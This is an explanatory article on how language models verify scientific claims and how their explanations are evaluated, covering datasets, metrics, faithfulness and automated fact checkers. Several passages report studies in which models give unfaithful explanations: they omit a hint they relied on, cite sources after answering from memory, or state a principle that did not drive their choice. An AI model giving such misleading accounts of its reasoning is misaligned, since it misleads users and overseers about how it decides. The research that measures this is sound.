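# How language models justify verdicts on scientific claims, and how their explanations, designs and confidence are tested

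## The task: a claim, its evidence, a verdict and an explanation

Scientific claim verification is the task of deciding whether a piece of evidence supports or contradicts a statement about a scientific finding. Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Fact or Fiction* to help researchers and members of the public who could not keep up with the literature, a problem that COVID-19 had just made acute. Their system selected sentences as evidence and assigned a label. A large language model, which is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to continue a prompt, can also write an explanation of why the label is right. That explanation may be persuasive but wrong, or correct but have little to do with how the model arrived at its label. Researchers have tried to detect both problems, and to find out whether searching for evidence, or having several models argue, gives better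 verdicts than one model answering once. Many of their experiments used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, or open models of about 8 billion parameters. Both are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so scores are hard to interpret without knowing which model was tested and when.

### The terms, and an invented example

A claim is a single checkable statement about a scientific finding. Wadden and colleagues count "The R0 of the novel coronavirus is 2.5" as a claim, but not a statement about what governments ought to do. A sentence that asserts two findings must be split into two claims. Evidence is the text, table or chart used to judge the claim. The verdict is the resulting label: supported, contradicted, or not enough evidence.

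A rationale is the set of evidence sentences marked as justifying a verdict. Wadden and colleagues require it to be minimal, and require that a domain expert, reading the sentences in the context of the abstract, could reasonably take them as settling the claim. An explanation is the text that a model writes to justify its verdict, including any reasoning it writes first. An explanation can be wrong in more ways than a rationale, because the model can add its own inferences instead of only pointing to existing sentences.

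The following example is invented. Neither the drug nor the trial exists.

> **Claim:** Drug A lowers stroke risk more in patients over 70 than in younger patients.
>
> **Evidence:**
> (S1) Investigators randomised 2,000 patients to drug A or placebo.
> (S2) Among patients over 70, strokes occurred in 20 of 500 on the drug and 40 of 500 on placebo.
> (S3) Among younger patients, strokes occurred in 10 of 500 on the drug and 40 of 500 on placebo.

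The verdict is "contradicted". In the older group the stroke rate fell from 8% to 4%, a drop of 4 percentage points, or 50% in relative terms. In the younger group it fell from 8% to 2%, a drop of 6 points, or 75%. The younger patients benefited more on both measures. The rationale is S2 and S3 together, because the comparison needs both sentences. A good explanation has to include that comparison, since the evidence doesn't state it.

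### Contradicted, or merely not supported

Deleting S3 changes the verdict to "not enough evidence", because nothing in the remaining text conflicts with the claim, though the claim is no more plausible than before. "Contradicted" means that the evidence is incompatible with the claim, which gives a reader reason to doubt it. "Not enough evidence" means that the evidence doesn't settle whether the claim is true, so a reader has reason to look for another study.

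Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) formalize the difference in *When Verification Fails*. Let a claim assert constraints c₁ to cₙ, and let E be the set of evidence pieces. Under the closed-world assumption, a verifier accepts the claim only if, for every cᵢ, some subset of E entails cᵢ, and rejects it otherwise. Under the open-world assumption, a verifier rejects the claim only if some subset of E entails its negation, and accepts it otherwise. If the evidence is consistent, the two rules differ only when it entails neither the claim nor its negation. In these cases, which are exactly the ones the label "not enough evidence" covers, the closed-world rule rejects the claim and the open-world rule accepts it. If S3 were deleted, for example, a closed-world verifier would reject the claim about drug A and an open-world verifier would accept it.

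The claim in the full example implies that the drug works in older patients, that it works in younger ones, and that the effect is larger in the older group. S2 and S3 support the first two parts. Only the comparison fails, and a reader has to combine two sentences to see that.

### A verdict on the evidence, or on the world

Each of these labels applies to a pair of one claim and one abstract, and doesn't establish whether the claim is true. Wadden and colleagues considered giving each claim a single truth label but decided against it, because doing so properly would take a systematic review by a team of experts. One paper can therefore support a claim that another contradicts, without anyone having made a mistake.

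Some claims have evidence both for and against them. In *SciFact-Open*, Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2022) searched 500,000 abstracts for evidence on 279 claims. They found at least two relevant abstracts for 81 of the claims, and 16 of those 81 had evidence on both sides. An example is the claim that teaching hospitals provide better care than non-teaching hospitals. An abstract reporting longer survival for women with gynaecological cancer at teaching centres supported it, but another found no marked effect of teaching status on outcomes in general.

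That example also shows evidence narrower than the claim. Annotators compared the scope of claim and abstract in 206 pairs and found a mismatch in 91 of them (44%). Wadden and colleagues handled these mismatches with a convention from FEVER, an earlier fact-checking dataset built on Wikipedia. When the evidence is narrower than the claim, supporting a special case counts as support, but refuting one counts as not enough evidence. When the evidence is broader, refuting the general statement refutes the claim, but supporting it counts as not enough evidence. All four rules make sense if a claim is read as saying that an effect holds in at least some cases. A reader who takes "teaching hospitals provide better care" as a general statement will find this far too lenient, and a model that answers "not enough evidence" on such a pair is marked wrong for an answer many scientists would call cautious.

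The strength of the evidence is another separate matter. *Retrieval augmented scientific claim verification* points out that only some datasets record the study design, which a clinician would want to know before relying on a result. In the drug example, the two falls in stroke rate differ by 2 percentage points, but the standard error of that difference is also about 2 points, so chance could easily have produced it. The reported figures contradict the claim, but this trial leaves open whether drug A would help younger patients more in general.

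### How the datasets were built

Scientists publish what they believe to be true, so anyone building a dataset of this kind has few false claims to draw on. Much of the difference between the datasets comes from how their builders dealt with this shortage.

SciFact, a 2020 dataset by Wadden and colleagues, has 1,409 claims and a collection of 5,183 abstracts. Annotators took sentences in which one paper cites another and rewrote them as claims without seeing the cited abstract. An expert then wrote negations of some of the claims, mostly by reversing the direction of an effect, and avoided obvious cues such as "not". To test whether the claims' wording gave away the verdict, Wadden and colleagues trained a model on the claims alone. It reached 44.5% accuracy, little better than always guessing the most common label. Other annotators assigned verdicts and marked rationales. On a re-annotated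 sample, their agreement by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.75 for verdicts and 0.71 for rationale sentences.

SciFact-Open checks most of SciFact's test claims against 500,000 abstracts, a collection about a hundred times larger than SciFact's. Because annotators could not read every abstract against every claim, they judged only the 250 most confident predictions from each of four existing systems. This gave 732 distinct claim-abstract pairs, of which 251 contained evidence. All other pairs are assumed to have "not enough evidence", so a later system can be marked wrong for finding a relevant abstract that all four systems missed.

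*NLI4CT* (Jullien, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) uses reports of breast cancer trials. Experts wrote a true statement about a section of one or two reports, then rewrote it to make it false, producing 2,400 statements in all. They also marked the facts that bear on each statement, on average about 8 of the 22 in a section. Half the statements are labelled entailment and half contradiction, and a model cannot answer that the evidence is insufficient. A larger version followed in 2024, with 7,400 statements according to *D-NLP at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024). Evidence is marked only in its training and development sets, as *SEME at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024) notes, so the 5,500 test statements have only labels.

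*SCITAB* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) pairs about 1,200 expert-verified claims from papers with the tables behind them. *SciVer* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) extends the task to evidence that mixes text with tables and charts, with 3,000 examples from 1,113 papers. According to Liu and colleagues, the false claims in NLI4CT, SCITAB and SciVer typically differ from true ones in a single prominent element, such as a flipped number, a reversed trend or a swapped name. A model can catch these by checking only the most obvious part of a claim. *SciClaimEval* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the published claim unchanged and alters the figure or table instead.

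CliniFact avoids manufactured falsehoods but, as a result, has no contradicted claims. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset for evaluating clinical research claims in large language models*, filled a template ("X is superior to Y in terms of Z") from the records of 992 clinical trials and paired each claim with an abstract linked to the trial. If the abstract reported the trial's results, a program labelled the pair "evidence" when the p-value was below 0.05 and "inconclusive" when it was higher. If the abstract only gave background, the label was "not enough information". In one trial, mean pain scores were 2.9 for patients given a nerve block and 3.0 for patients given injections around the joint (p = 0.76). The claim that the nerve block was superior is therefore inconclusive rather than contradicted, since failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. Reviewers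 checked the test set by hand, agreed with the automatic label in 80% of cases and corrected the rest.

Later papers handle that middle label in incompatible ways, so two scores reported on CliniFact may come from different tasks. *CLSGen* (2026) merges it with "not enough information" to leave two classes. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) discards all 383 inconclusive pairs and adds claims from SciFact to obtain some contradictions.

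MissciPlus, which Max Glockner and colleagues released in 2024, uses health claims already in circulation that cite a real paper and misrepresent it. Annotators wrote out the faulty step of reasoning that leads from the paper to the claim. CLAIM-BENCH, introduced in *Can AI Validate Science?* (Javaji, Cao and colleagues, 2025), has no false claims because it tests whether a model can find the claims in a paper and the passages that back each one. Doctoral students marked both in 100 AI papers. People find this hard too, as agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.66 for claims but only 0.30 for evidence passages.

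| Dataset | Evidence | Labels | Human justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | Abstracts | Supported, contradicted, not enough evidence | Rationale sentences |
| SciFact-Open | Abstracts | The same three | None required |
| CliniFact | Abstracts | Evidence, inconclusive, not enough information | None |
| NLI4CT | Trial report sections | Entailment, contradiction | Marked facts |
| SciTab | Tables | Supported, refuted, not enough information | None |
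| SciVer | Text, tables, charts | Entailed, refuted | Marked evidence |
| MissciPlus | Passages from the misrepresented paper | Types of fallacy | Written-out faulty reasoning |
| CLAIM-BENCH | Full papers | None | Linked passages |

Only MissciPlus contains reasoning that people wrote in their own words, and that reasoning is deliberately flawed. The other datasets provide at most a list of the correct evidence sentences, so a researcher grading a model's explanation has no reference explanation to compare it with.

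### Ways of getting a verdict

The older method is an entailment model, or natural language inference (NLI) model. It takes the evidence as a premise and the claim as a hypothesis, and outputs three probabilities that sum to one: that the premise entails the hypothesis, that it contradicts it, and that it is neutral. These correspond to the three verdicts. Such models are small and need little compute, but they are trained mostly on short pairs of texts, and developers often feed them one evidence sentence at a time. This fails on the drug example, because S2 and S3 are each neutral towards the claim when read alone. The rule for combining sentences also matters. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues add up the entailment and contradiction probabilities over five sentences, weighted by relevance, leave out the neutral probabilities, and assign whichever verdict has at least 52% of the total. The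 result is therefore "not enough evidence" only when the two sides are almost equal, and five irrelevant sentences will usually produce a firm verdict.

Chain-of-thought is text in which a language model works through intermediate steps before giving its answer. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google popularised the technique in 2022 by putting worked examples in the prompt, and developers have since trained models to produce such text without being asked. For drug A, the model might compute the two falls in stroke rate and compare them before giving the verdict. A model generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it, so reasoning written before the verdict can influence it, while an explanation written afterwards cannot. Even reasoning written first may not have influenced the verdict in a given case, and Zhang and colleagues caution that such explanations can be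 biased or misleading.

"Zero-shot" means that a model answers without worked examples, but the word covers two quite different experiments. In one, the prompt contains the evidence. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues supply five sentences with each claim and instruct the model to use nothing else, which tests reading and reasoning. In the other, the prompt contains only the claim. *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* describes a test of this kind, with 20 clinical statements such as "Mercaptopurine is indicated for maintenance of remission of Crohn's Disease"; the models had to answer true or false and give a reason. Here the model relies on memory, meaning whatever it absorbed in training, and its verdict is about the world. A model asked about drug A in this way could do no better than guess or decline. (In the 2020 SciFact paper "zero-shot" has yet another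 meaning: a system trained on FEVER and not on SciFact.)

### Scoring the verdicts

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the human label. It can make a model look better than it is when one label is much more common than the others, so most studies also report measures for each label separately. Precision for "contradicted" is the share of the model's "contradicted" verdicts that are right. Recall is the share of truly contradicted claims that the model labels "contradicted". F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), which is low whenever either is low. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

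Suppose a test has 100 claims: 60 supported, 20 contradicted and 20 with not enough evidence. A model that tends to label claims "supported" gets all 60 supported claims right, along with 10 of the contradicted claims and 5 of those with not enough evidence. It wrongly labels the other 25 "supported".

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 60/85 = 0.71 | 60/60 = 1.00 | 0.83 |
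| Contradicted | 10/10 = 1.00 | 10/20 = 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Not enough evidence | 5/5 = 1.00 | 5/20 = 0.25 | 0.40 |

Accuracy is 75%, but macro-F1 is 63% because the model misses most of the cases where it should withhold judgement. Gaps of this size occur in practice. In January 2025, a version of Llama 3 70B fine-tuned on the task reached 53.6% accuracy and 38.1% macro-F1 on CliniFact.

An F1 score can also depend on more than the choice of label. In SciFact's original scoring, a system must first find the right abstract, and under the stricter variant an abstract counts only if the sentences the system chose include at least one complete human rationale. A system that scores an F1 of 0.47 this way has a very different ability from one that scores 0.47 on claims supplied with their evidence.

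## What makes an explanation good: four properties that come apart

Explanations are harder to grade than verdicts because people may mean different things when they call an explanation good. We can split the explanation of a verdict V on a claim C, given evidence E, into atomic statements s₁ to sₙ, the smallest parts that a reader can check separately.

- The explanation is supported if E entails every sᵢ. If E entails only some of them, it is partly supported.
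- It is sufficient if the statements, taken as true, justify V for every part of C.
- It is faithful if it reflects what in fact led the model to V.
- It is plausible if it convinces a reader.

A verdict V is correct if it matches the human label, regardless of the explanation. If an explanation is both supported, meaning E entails every statement in it, and sufficient, meaning the statements justify V, then V follows from E. Neither property guarantees this alone. The verdict "not enough evidence" is hard to fit into this scheme, because justifying it requires a statement about what E leaves out, and no sentence in E entails that.

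### Four explanations for drug A

The invented claim was that drug A lowers stroke risk more in patients over 70 than in younger patients. In the trial, risk fell from 8% to 4% in the older group and from 8% to 2% in the younger one, so the right verdict is "contradicted". Here are four explanations a model might write.

One explanation covers only the older group and gives the verdict "supported": "Among patients over 70, strokes occurred in 4% on drug A and 8% on placebo. Their risk was half as high on the drug." Another contains a false figure and gives the verdict "contradicted": "Stroke risk fell from 8% to 4% in patients over 70 and from 8% to 1% in younger patients. The younger patients benefited more." A third accompanies a verdict of "contradicted" that came from memory: "Stroke risk fell by 4 percentage points in patients over 70 and by 6 points in younger patients, or by 50% and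 75%. The younger patients benefited more on both measures." The last invents a mechanism and gives the verdict "supported": "Drug A stops clots from forming in stiff arteries, which are far more common after 70. The trial found the largest benefit in that group."

Nobody can tell from the text alone how a model reached its verdict, so that part has to be stipulated.

In "older group only", the evidence supports every statement, but the explanation leaves out the younger patients and the verdict is wrong. If the model did overlook those patients, the explanation is also faithful, and a careful reader can use it to see where the model went wrong. The explanation passes a check of each statement only because it omits the step "so older patients benefit more", which the check would have caught.

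"False figure" has the right verdict and a valid argument, but the 1% figure should be 2%. If the model misread the trial as reporting 1%, the explanation is faithful. The error doesn't affect the verdict, but it would matter to anyone who copied the number into a review.

For "verdict from memory", suppose the trial were real and the model had learned its result in training. The model takes the verdict "contradicted" from memory and then picks out figures that fit. A reader who checks the explanation against the evidence will find nothing wrong, because the argument is sound. The problem appears if someone swaps the figures for the two age groups. The evidence then supports the claim, but the model still answers "contradicted".

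The evidence supports neither statement in "invented mechanism", and it conflicts with the second. The reasoning still counts as sufficient, because the verdict would follow if both statements were true. A model that can make up its premises can easily produce sufficient reasoning. If this model also answers "supported" to most claims whatever the evidence, the explanation is unfaithful too.

| Explanation | Verdict | Supported | Sufficient | Faithful | Plausible |
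|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older group only | Wrong | Yes | No | Yes | To a hasty reader |
| False figure | Right | Partly | Yes | Yes | Until someone checks the figure |
| Verdict from memory | Right | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Invented mechanism | Wrong | No | Yes | No | Until someone reads the trial |

Real models that reach similar verdicts can also differ in their reasoning. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B 84 false claims from MissciPlus, each with the study it misrepresents. With the full study and detailed instructions in the prompt, GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B rejected the claims about equally often (75% and 73%), but GPT-5's reasoning matched a human expert's for 32% of the claims and Qwen3-32B's for only 15.5%. Reasoning that differs from the expert's can still be good, so Ghafoor and colleagues separately judged whether the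 unmatched reasoning was grounded in the study, relevant to the claim and sufficient for the verdict.

Right answers can also come with unfaithful explanations. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 medical exam questions. The models got 86% to 92% right. When the prompt included a hint naming the correct option, accuracy rose to 99% or 100%, but ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations.

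### Convincing people and describing the model

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard definitions of plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge will rely on reasons that played no part in the prediction. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, cite experiments in which such explanations hid a model's reliance on race or gender.

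Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate explanations can only measure plausibility, not faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model reasoned would not need an explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. For example, a system could highlight random content words when its model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the better-looking explanations and make fewer mistakes, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with the predictions. A test of faithfulness also should not depend on correct labels, since a wrong prediction needs a faithful explanation as much as a right one does. By the same reasoning, a model whose chosen sentences match SciFact's human rationales has found the right evidence but may not have used it to reach its verdict.

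Jacovi and Goldberg's other main argument is that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. Researchers had mostly treated it as a yes-or-no property, and they usually ended up finding a counterexample that showed a method was not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg expected this to continue indefinitely, because an explanation simplifies the model's reasoning and so loses information, and the two will always diverge on some inputs. A standard that every method fails can't help researchers choose between methods. They proposed asking instead whether a method is faithful enough to be useful, either for a particular model and task or for a particular region of inputs. A method might be good enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions. They left the formal definition of such a scale to others.

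This argument shows that no method will be faithful everywhere. An explanation is still flawed if it misstates where a verdict came from, as "verdict from memory" does.

A scale also needs agreement on what it measures. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that faithfulness is incompletely specified. Everyone agrees that a faithful explanation must represent the model accurately, but it is often unclear what the explanation is supposed to tell us about the model. If a system highlights a sentence, this could mean that the verdict depends on that sentence, or that the sentence alone would be enough to produce it. When an abstract reports its main finding twice, either sentence may be enough to produce the verdict, yet deleting one may not change it. Shanklin and colleagues compare three existing measures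 and show that any two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that the measure has to be chosen to suit the explanation's use. Their analysis covers highlighted text and importance scores. Free-text explanations probably leave even more room for interpretation, because a phrase like "the younger patients benefited more" doesn't mention the model.

### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

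"Faithfulness" usually means support in work on summarisation and on retrieval, where a system searches a collection for evidence and places it in the prompt. In *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026), for example, a "faithfulness hallucination" is output that contradicts or ignores the text in the prompt, or adds invented information to it. In interpretability research, which studies how models arrive at their outputs, the word means fidelity to the model's reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) says that many researchers confuse the two.

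Both senses come from the everyday idea of being true to an original. The original is a document in the case of a summary, and the model's computation in the case of an account of the model's behaviour. When a model explains its verdict on a scientific claim, it both summarises a document and accounts for its own behaviour, so both senses apply to the explanation.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, which others had called "answer faithfulness". They call it faithful only if the document also causally influenced the statement. This is stricter than the interpretability sense, in which a model could faithfully cite a document that misled it.

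Wallat and colleagues were mainly worried about the "verdict from memory" case, in which a model answers from memory and then looks for a document to cite. To test for this, they had Command-R+, a 2024 model trained for retrieval, answer questions with citations. They took short phrases for which the model had cited a source, usually two to four tokens long, added them without context to the end of other documents, and ran the questions again. The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was a random one, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. They read this as evidence that the model matches words after the fact. However, the 57% is how often the model cited a relevant document for a planted phrase, so it doesn't tell us what share of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. It is also less unreasonable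 to cite a relevant document that now contains the phrase than a random one.

Calling support "faithfulness" can make weak systems look good. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) points out that a model that refuses every question scores 100% on a measure that counts only made-up content. When told not to invent anything, ChatGPT-5-mini scored close to 100% on long documents, largely because it answered "not mentioned" even when the information was there. A claim-verification model could score similarly by always answering "not enough evidence" and explaining very little.

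From here on, "faithful" means only that an explanation reflects how the model reached its verdict, and "supported" means only that the evidence backs it. Despite its name, the Supported Faithfulness Score (2026) measures support, because it assesses how far the evidence backs an explanation's atomic statements.

### Which property does a user need?

Suppose a clinician reads the "verdict from memory" explanation with the trial report open. She checks the figures, follows the comparison and accepts the verdict. The model recalled that verdict instead of deriving it from the comparison, but it is not obvious that she has lost anything as a result.

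In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) propose that decision-makers treat a model's explanations as arguments to evaluate critically, not as faithful accounts of its reasoning. In their medical example, the model lays out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, and the doctor decides. The quality of an argument depends on its premises and logic, whoever or whatever produced it. They also doubt that existing tests can establish faithfulness in language models, whose answers can change between runs or because of a missing comma.

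Human fact-checkers work somewhat similarly. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten of them in 2024. One said that the arguments in a fact-check must completely justify its conclusion, and that if they don't, the team stops and works on the article more. But the published explanation presents often chaotic research as an orderly process, so it isn't a full record of how the fact-checker reached the conclusion. The interviewees insisted that readers be able to retrace the check from the sources.

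However, they wanted more than an argument from automated tools. They asked how the evidence justified the verdict, how the tool had arrived at it, and what data its developers had trained it on. One said that an opaque tool may offer a justification but no warrant, meaning no reason to trust the beliefs one gets from it. Some details of the process would be easy to provide, since a system can log the sources it searched and the keywords it used even if nobody understands the model's internal computation.

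Herrewijnen and colleagues don't fully apply their own position either. They describe usefulness for decisions as a complement to faithfulness, and write that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon". This is hard to reconcile with treating explanations as arguments, because if the clinician has verified every premise and every step, she can act on this verdict as safely as the evidence allows, even when the explanation is unfaithful.

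The more serious difficulty is that people may not check the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 208 crowdworkers. Each saw eight claims, each with a verdict from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, and could click to open two evidence documents. For each claim, they chose between using the model's verdict and doing more research. Participants named the evidence as their most useful source in every condition, but used it less often when the model also gave an explanation in prose. Those who trusted the system more relied more on its explanations. An explanation's faithfulness would be unimportant if people checked the evidence, but the explanation can discourage them from checking it.

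The opposing view is that a user usually wants to know more than whether one verdict is right. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that unfaithful explanations can give users unjustified confidence and hide how a model fails. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a developer who reads an explanation of a wrong prediction to find out which irrelevant feature the model relied on. If the explanation is unfaithful, the developer may fix the wrong thing. In the drug A example, a developer who read the "verdict from memory" explanation would conclude that the model is good at comparing subgroups, and would discover the mistake on the first trial that was not in its training data.

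Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this concern into a measurement. Their principle is that someone who has read a faithful explanation should be better at guessing the model's answers to similar questions. They had 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answer questions such as whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease. Five models, some of them also among the 18, then predicted each model's answer for a similar profile, with and without seeing its explanation of the original answer. If their accuracy is a₀ without the explanation and a₁ with it, the score is

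(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀),

the net share of the predictors' errors that the explanation removes. A rise from 70% to 80%, for instance, gives a score of one third. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations did carry real information about their behaviour. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the sexes were swapped, so that continuing would kill the women, it chose to swerve. A reader could have found the first explanation reasonable as an argument, and only the second answer shows that the stated principle didn't determine the choice.

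These questions involve short profiles and moral dilemmas, with no evidence text to check, so the percentages may not carry over to scientific claims. An explanation could also help someone predict a model's answers without describing its computation. Still, someone deciding where to rely on a model needs to predict its answers. The clinician with one claim and one abstract can manage without a faithful explanation if she checks the claim herself. A team that screens thousands of claims and reads a handful of the explanations relies on the model to work the same way on the rest. The team learns little about whether it does from the explanations it reads, even if each one gives a supported, sufficient argument.

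## Is each statement backed by the evidence?

A team that screens thousands of claims cannot check every explanation against its evidence by hand, so a program must do some of the work. Support is the easiest of the four properties to check automatically, because this requires only the explanation and the evidence, not knowledge of how the model reached its verdict. Most methods split the explanation into atomic statements, check each one against the evidence, and average the results.

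Current models still make unsupported statements when they summarise documents supplied in the prompt. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 test of this task by the company Vectara. The latest models from four leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had hallucination rates from 6.5% to 19.2%. The older GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a lower rate, 5.6%.

### Scoring an answer by its parts

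The best-known ancestor of these methods is FActScore. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked models for short biographies and checked them against Wikipedia. They scored single facts because a sentence was too large a unit: 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. If A is the list of atomic facts in a response y, and C is the source, the response scores

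f(y) = (number of facts in A that C supports) / (number of facts in A).

A model's score is the average share of statements in its responses that a given source supports, counting only the prompts it answers. A true statement counts as unsupported if the source doesn't mention it. This suits scientific claim verification, where the verdict also depends only on the evidence provided. Human annotators scored the ChatGPT of early 2023 at 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, at 71.5%.

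The formula assumes that whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate, that every fact matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia roughly satisfy these assumptions, but explanations of scientific verdicts often don't. People can reasonably disagree about whether a trial supports "drug A worked well in younger patients". The size of each group matters less to the drug A verdict than the comparison between the groups, but the formula would weight these facts equally. When the evidence includes several papers, some may conflict, as they did for 16 claims in SciFact-Open. Min and colleagues advise against using the score for nuanced or debatable facts.

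Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so the researchers also built an automatic version in which a language model reads retrieved Wikipedia passages and judges each fact. The best variants came within 2 percentage points of the score that human checkers gave a system. Matching an overall score is easier than judging each fact correctly, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected facts cancel out. ChatGPT judged single facts better than a method built on a smaller open model, but its overall score was sometimes less accurate because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts. An accurate average over many explanations therefore doesn't show that a checker is reliable on a single one, such as the one a clinician is reading.

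### Splitting without losing meaning

Splitting an explanation into atomic statements can introduce errors. "The younger patients benefited more" is clear within the drug A explanation, but on its own it leaves out the drug and the comparison group. *DecMetrics* (2025) measures one kind of loss by recombining the atomic statements and using an entailment model to estimate the probability that they entail the original text.

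*The Warrant Gap* (2026) studies the same problem for claims instead of explanations. Forcing every claim into six slots (who, what, when, where, why and how) can break a short claim into fragments too vague to check. Splitting the claim into as many facts as it contains avoided the largest losses. The study also checked each fact a second time with the full claim as context, which would help with a fragment like the one about younger patients.

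### How accurate are the checkers?

The main public test is LLM-AggreFact, which has 29,320 statements from 11 datasets. Each statement comes with a document and a human label of supported or unsupported. Checkers are usually scored by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported statements they accept and the share of unsupported statements they reject. Random guessing scores 50%.

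In November 2026 Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells GauntletScore, reported that it scored 79.5%, level with the best published checker. GauntletScore gives each statement to two commercial models, adds a third unless both confidently accept it, and judges a statement contradicted only if two models agree that it is. The combination caught 77.2% of unsupported statements, compared with 66.6% for one of the models alone, but it accepted fewer of the supported ones (81.9% compared with 89.1%).

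These error rates distort any score built on the checker. Suppose that the evidence supports a share p of an explanation's statements, and that the checker accepts a share a of supported statements and catches a share b of unsupported ones. The expected score is then

ap + (1 − b)(1 − p) = (1 − b) + (a + b − 1)p.

With a = 0.891 and b = 0.666, a fully supported explanation scores 89% on average, a half-supported one 61%, and an unsupported one 33%. The factor a + b − 1 equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, which is about 0.59 for the best checkers. A true difference of 10 points between two models would therefore be measured as roughly 6.

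This calculation assumes that error rates are the same across texts, but they vary widely. The leading checkers score about 90% on one of the 11 datasets but only about 60% on ExpertQA, a set of answers to questions written by experts. *MuninAI* (2026) found a similar spread for MiniCheck, a checker with fewer than a billion parameters. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random good case above a random bad one, was 0.95 for question answering but only 0.71 and 0.72 for two other tasks. Scientists would have to test a checker on their own kind of text before trusting the scores.

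Splitting helps with long texts. In one set of news summaries, Hobbs and Hinson found that the single model caught 21 of 57 unsupported summaries and GauntletScore caught 33. The improvement came largely from checking each summary one sentence at a time, which exposed single wrong details in otherwise accurate text. On statements from Wikipedia, however, the same strictness made GauntletScore reject fair paraphrases. It accepted 71% of the supported statements, compared with 88% for the single model.

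Small checkers can also write out their reasoning, as the 1-billion-parameter model in *ThinknCheck* (2026) does before giving its judgement. The model's developers trained it only on examples where GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human label, which excluded about 21% of those available. The excluded examples probably include many of the hardest.

### Checking what the model declares

Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, takes the language model out of the checking step altogether. In his test, an optimisation program chooses credit cards for a customer and a language model explains the choice. For each statement, the model also fills in a record of its type and of the evidence items, names and numbers it cites. Four checks, which Gupta calls gates, then run on these records:

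- Every cited evidence item exists.
- Every name appears on a list drawn from the evidence.
- Every number matches one in the evidence, character for character.
- The evidence is of the right type. A comparison between cards, for example, must cite a record of which card won in that category.

The program deletes any statement that fails, after optionally returning the errors to the model for one attempt at repair.

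| Model | Share of statements that pass, before and after repair | Passing statements per explanation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.7%, 28.0% | 1.60, 1.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.1%, 41.3% | 4.29, 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1%, 54.3% | 7.15, 6.67 |

Repair improved Sonnet's pass rate slightly, but users received fewer statements because the model dropped some that it couldn't fix. GPT-4o-mini's results show more clearly that the pass rate can rise while output falls. Its pass rate was higher when it saw only a brief summary of the evidence than when it saw all of it (26.1% against 19.7%), but it produced fewer passing statements per explanation (1.29 against 1.60). With only the summary, it wrote fewer and less risky statements. Gupta concludes that researchers must report the pass rate and the volume of output together. Min and colleagues had already recommended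 publishing FActScore alongside the number of facts and the share of prompts that a model declines to answer.

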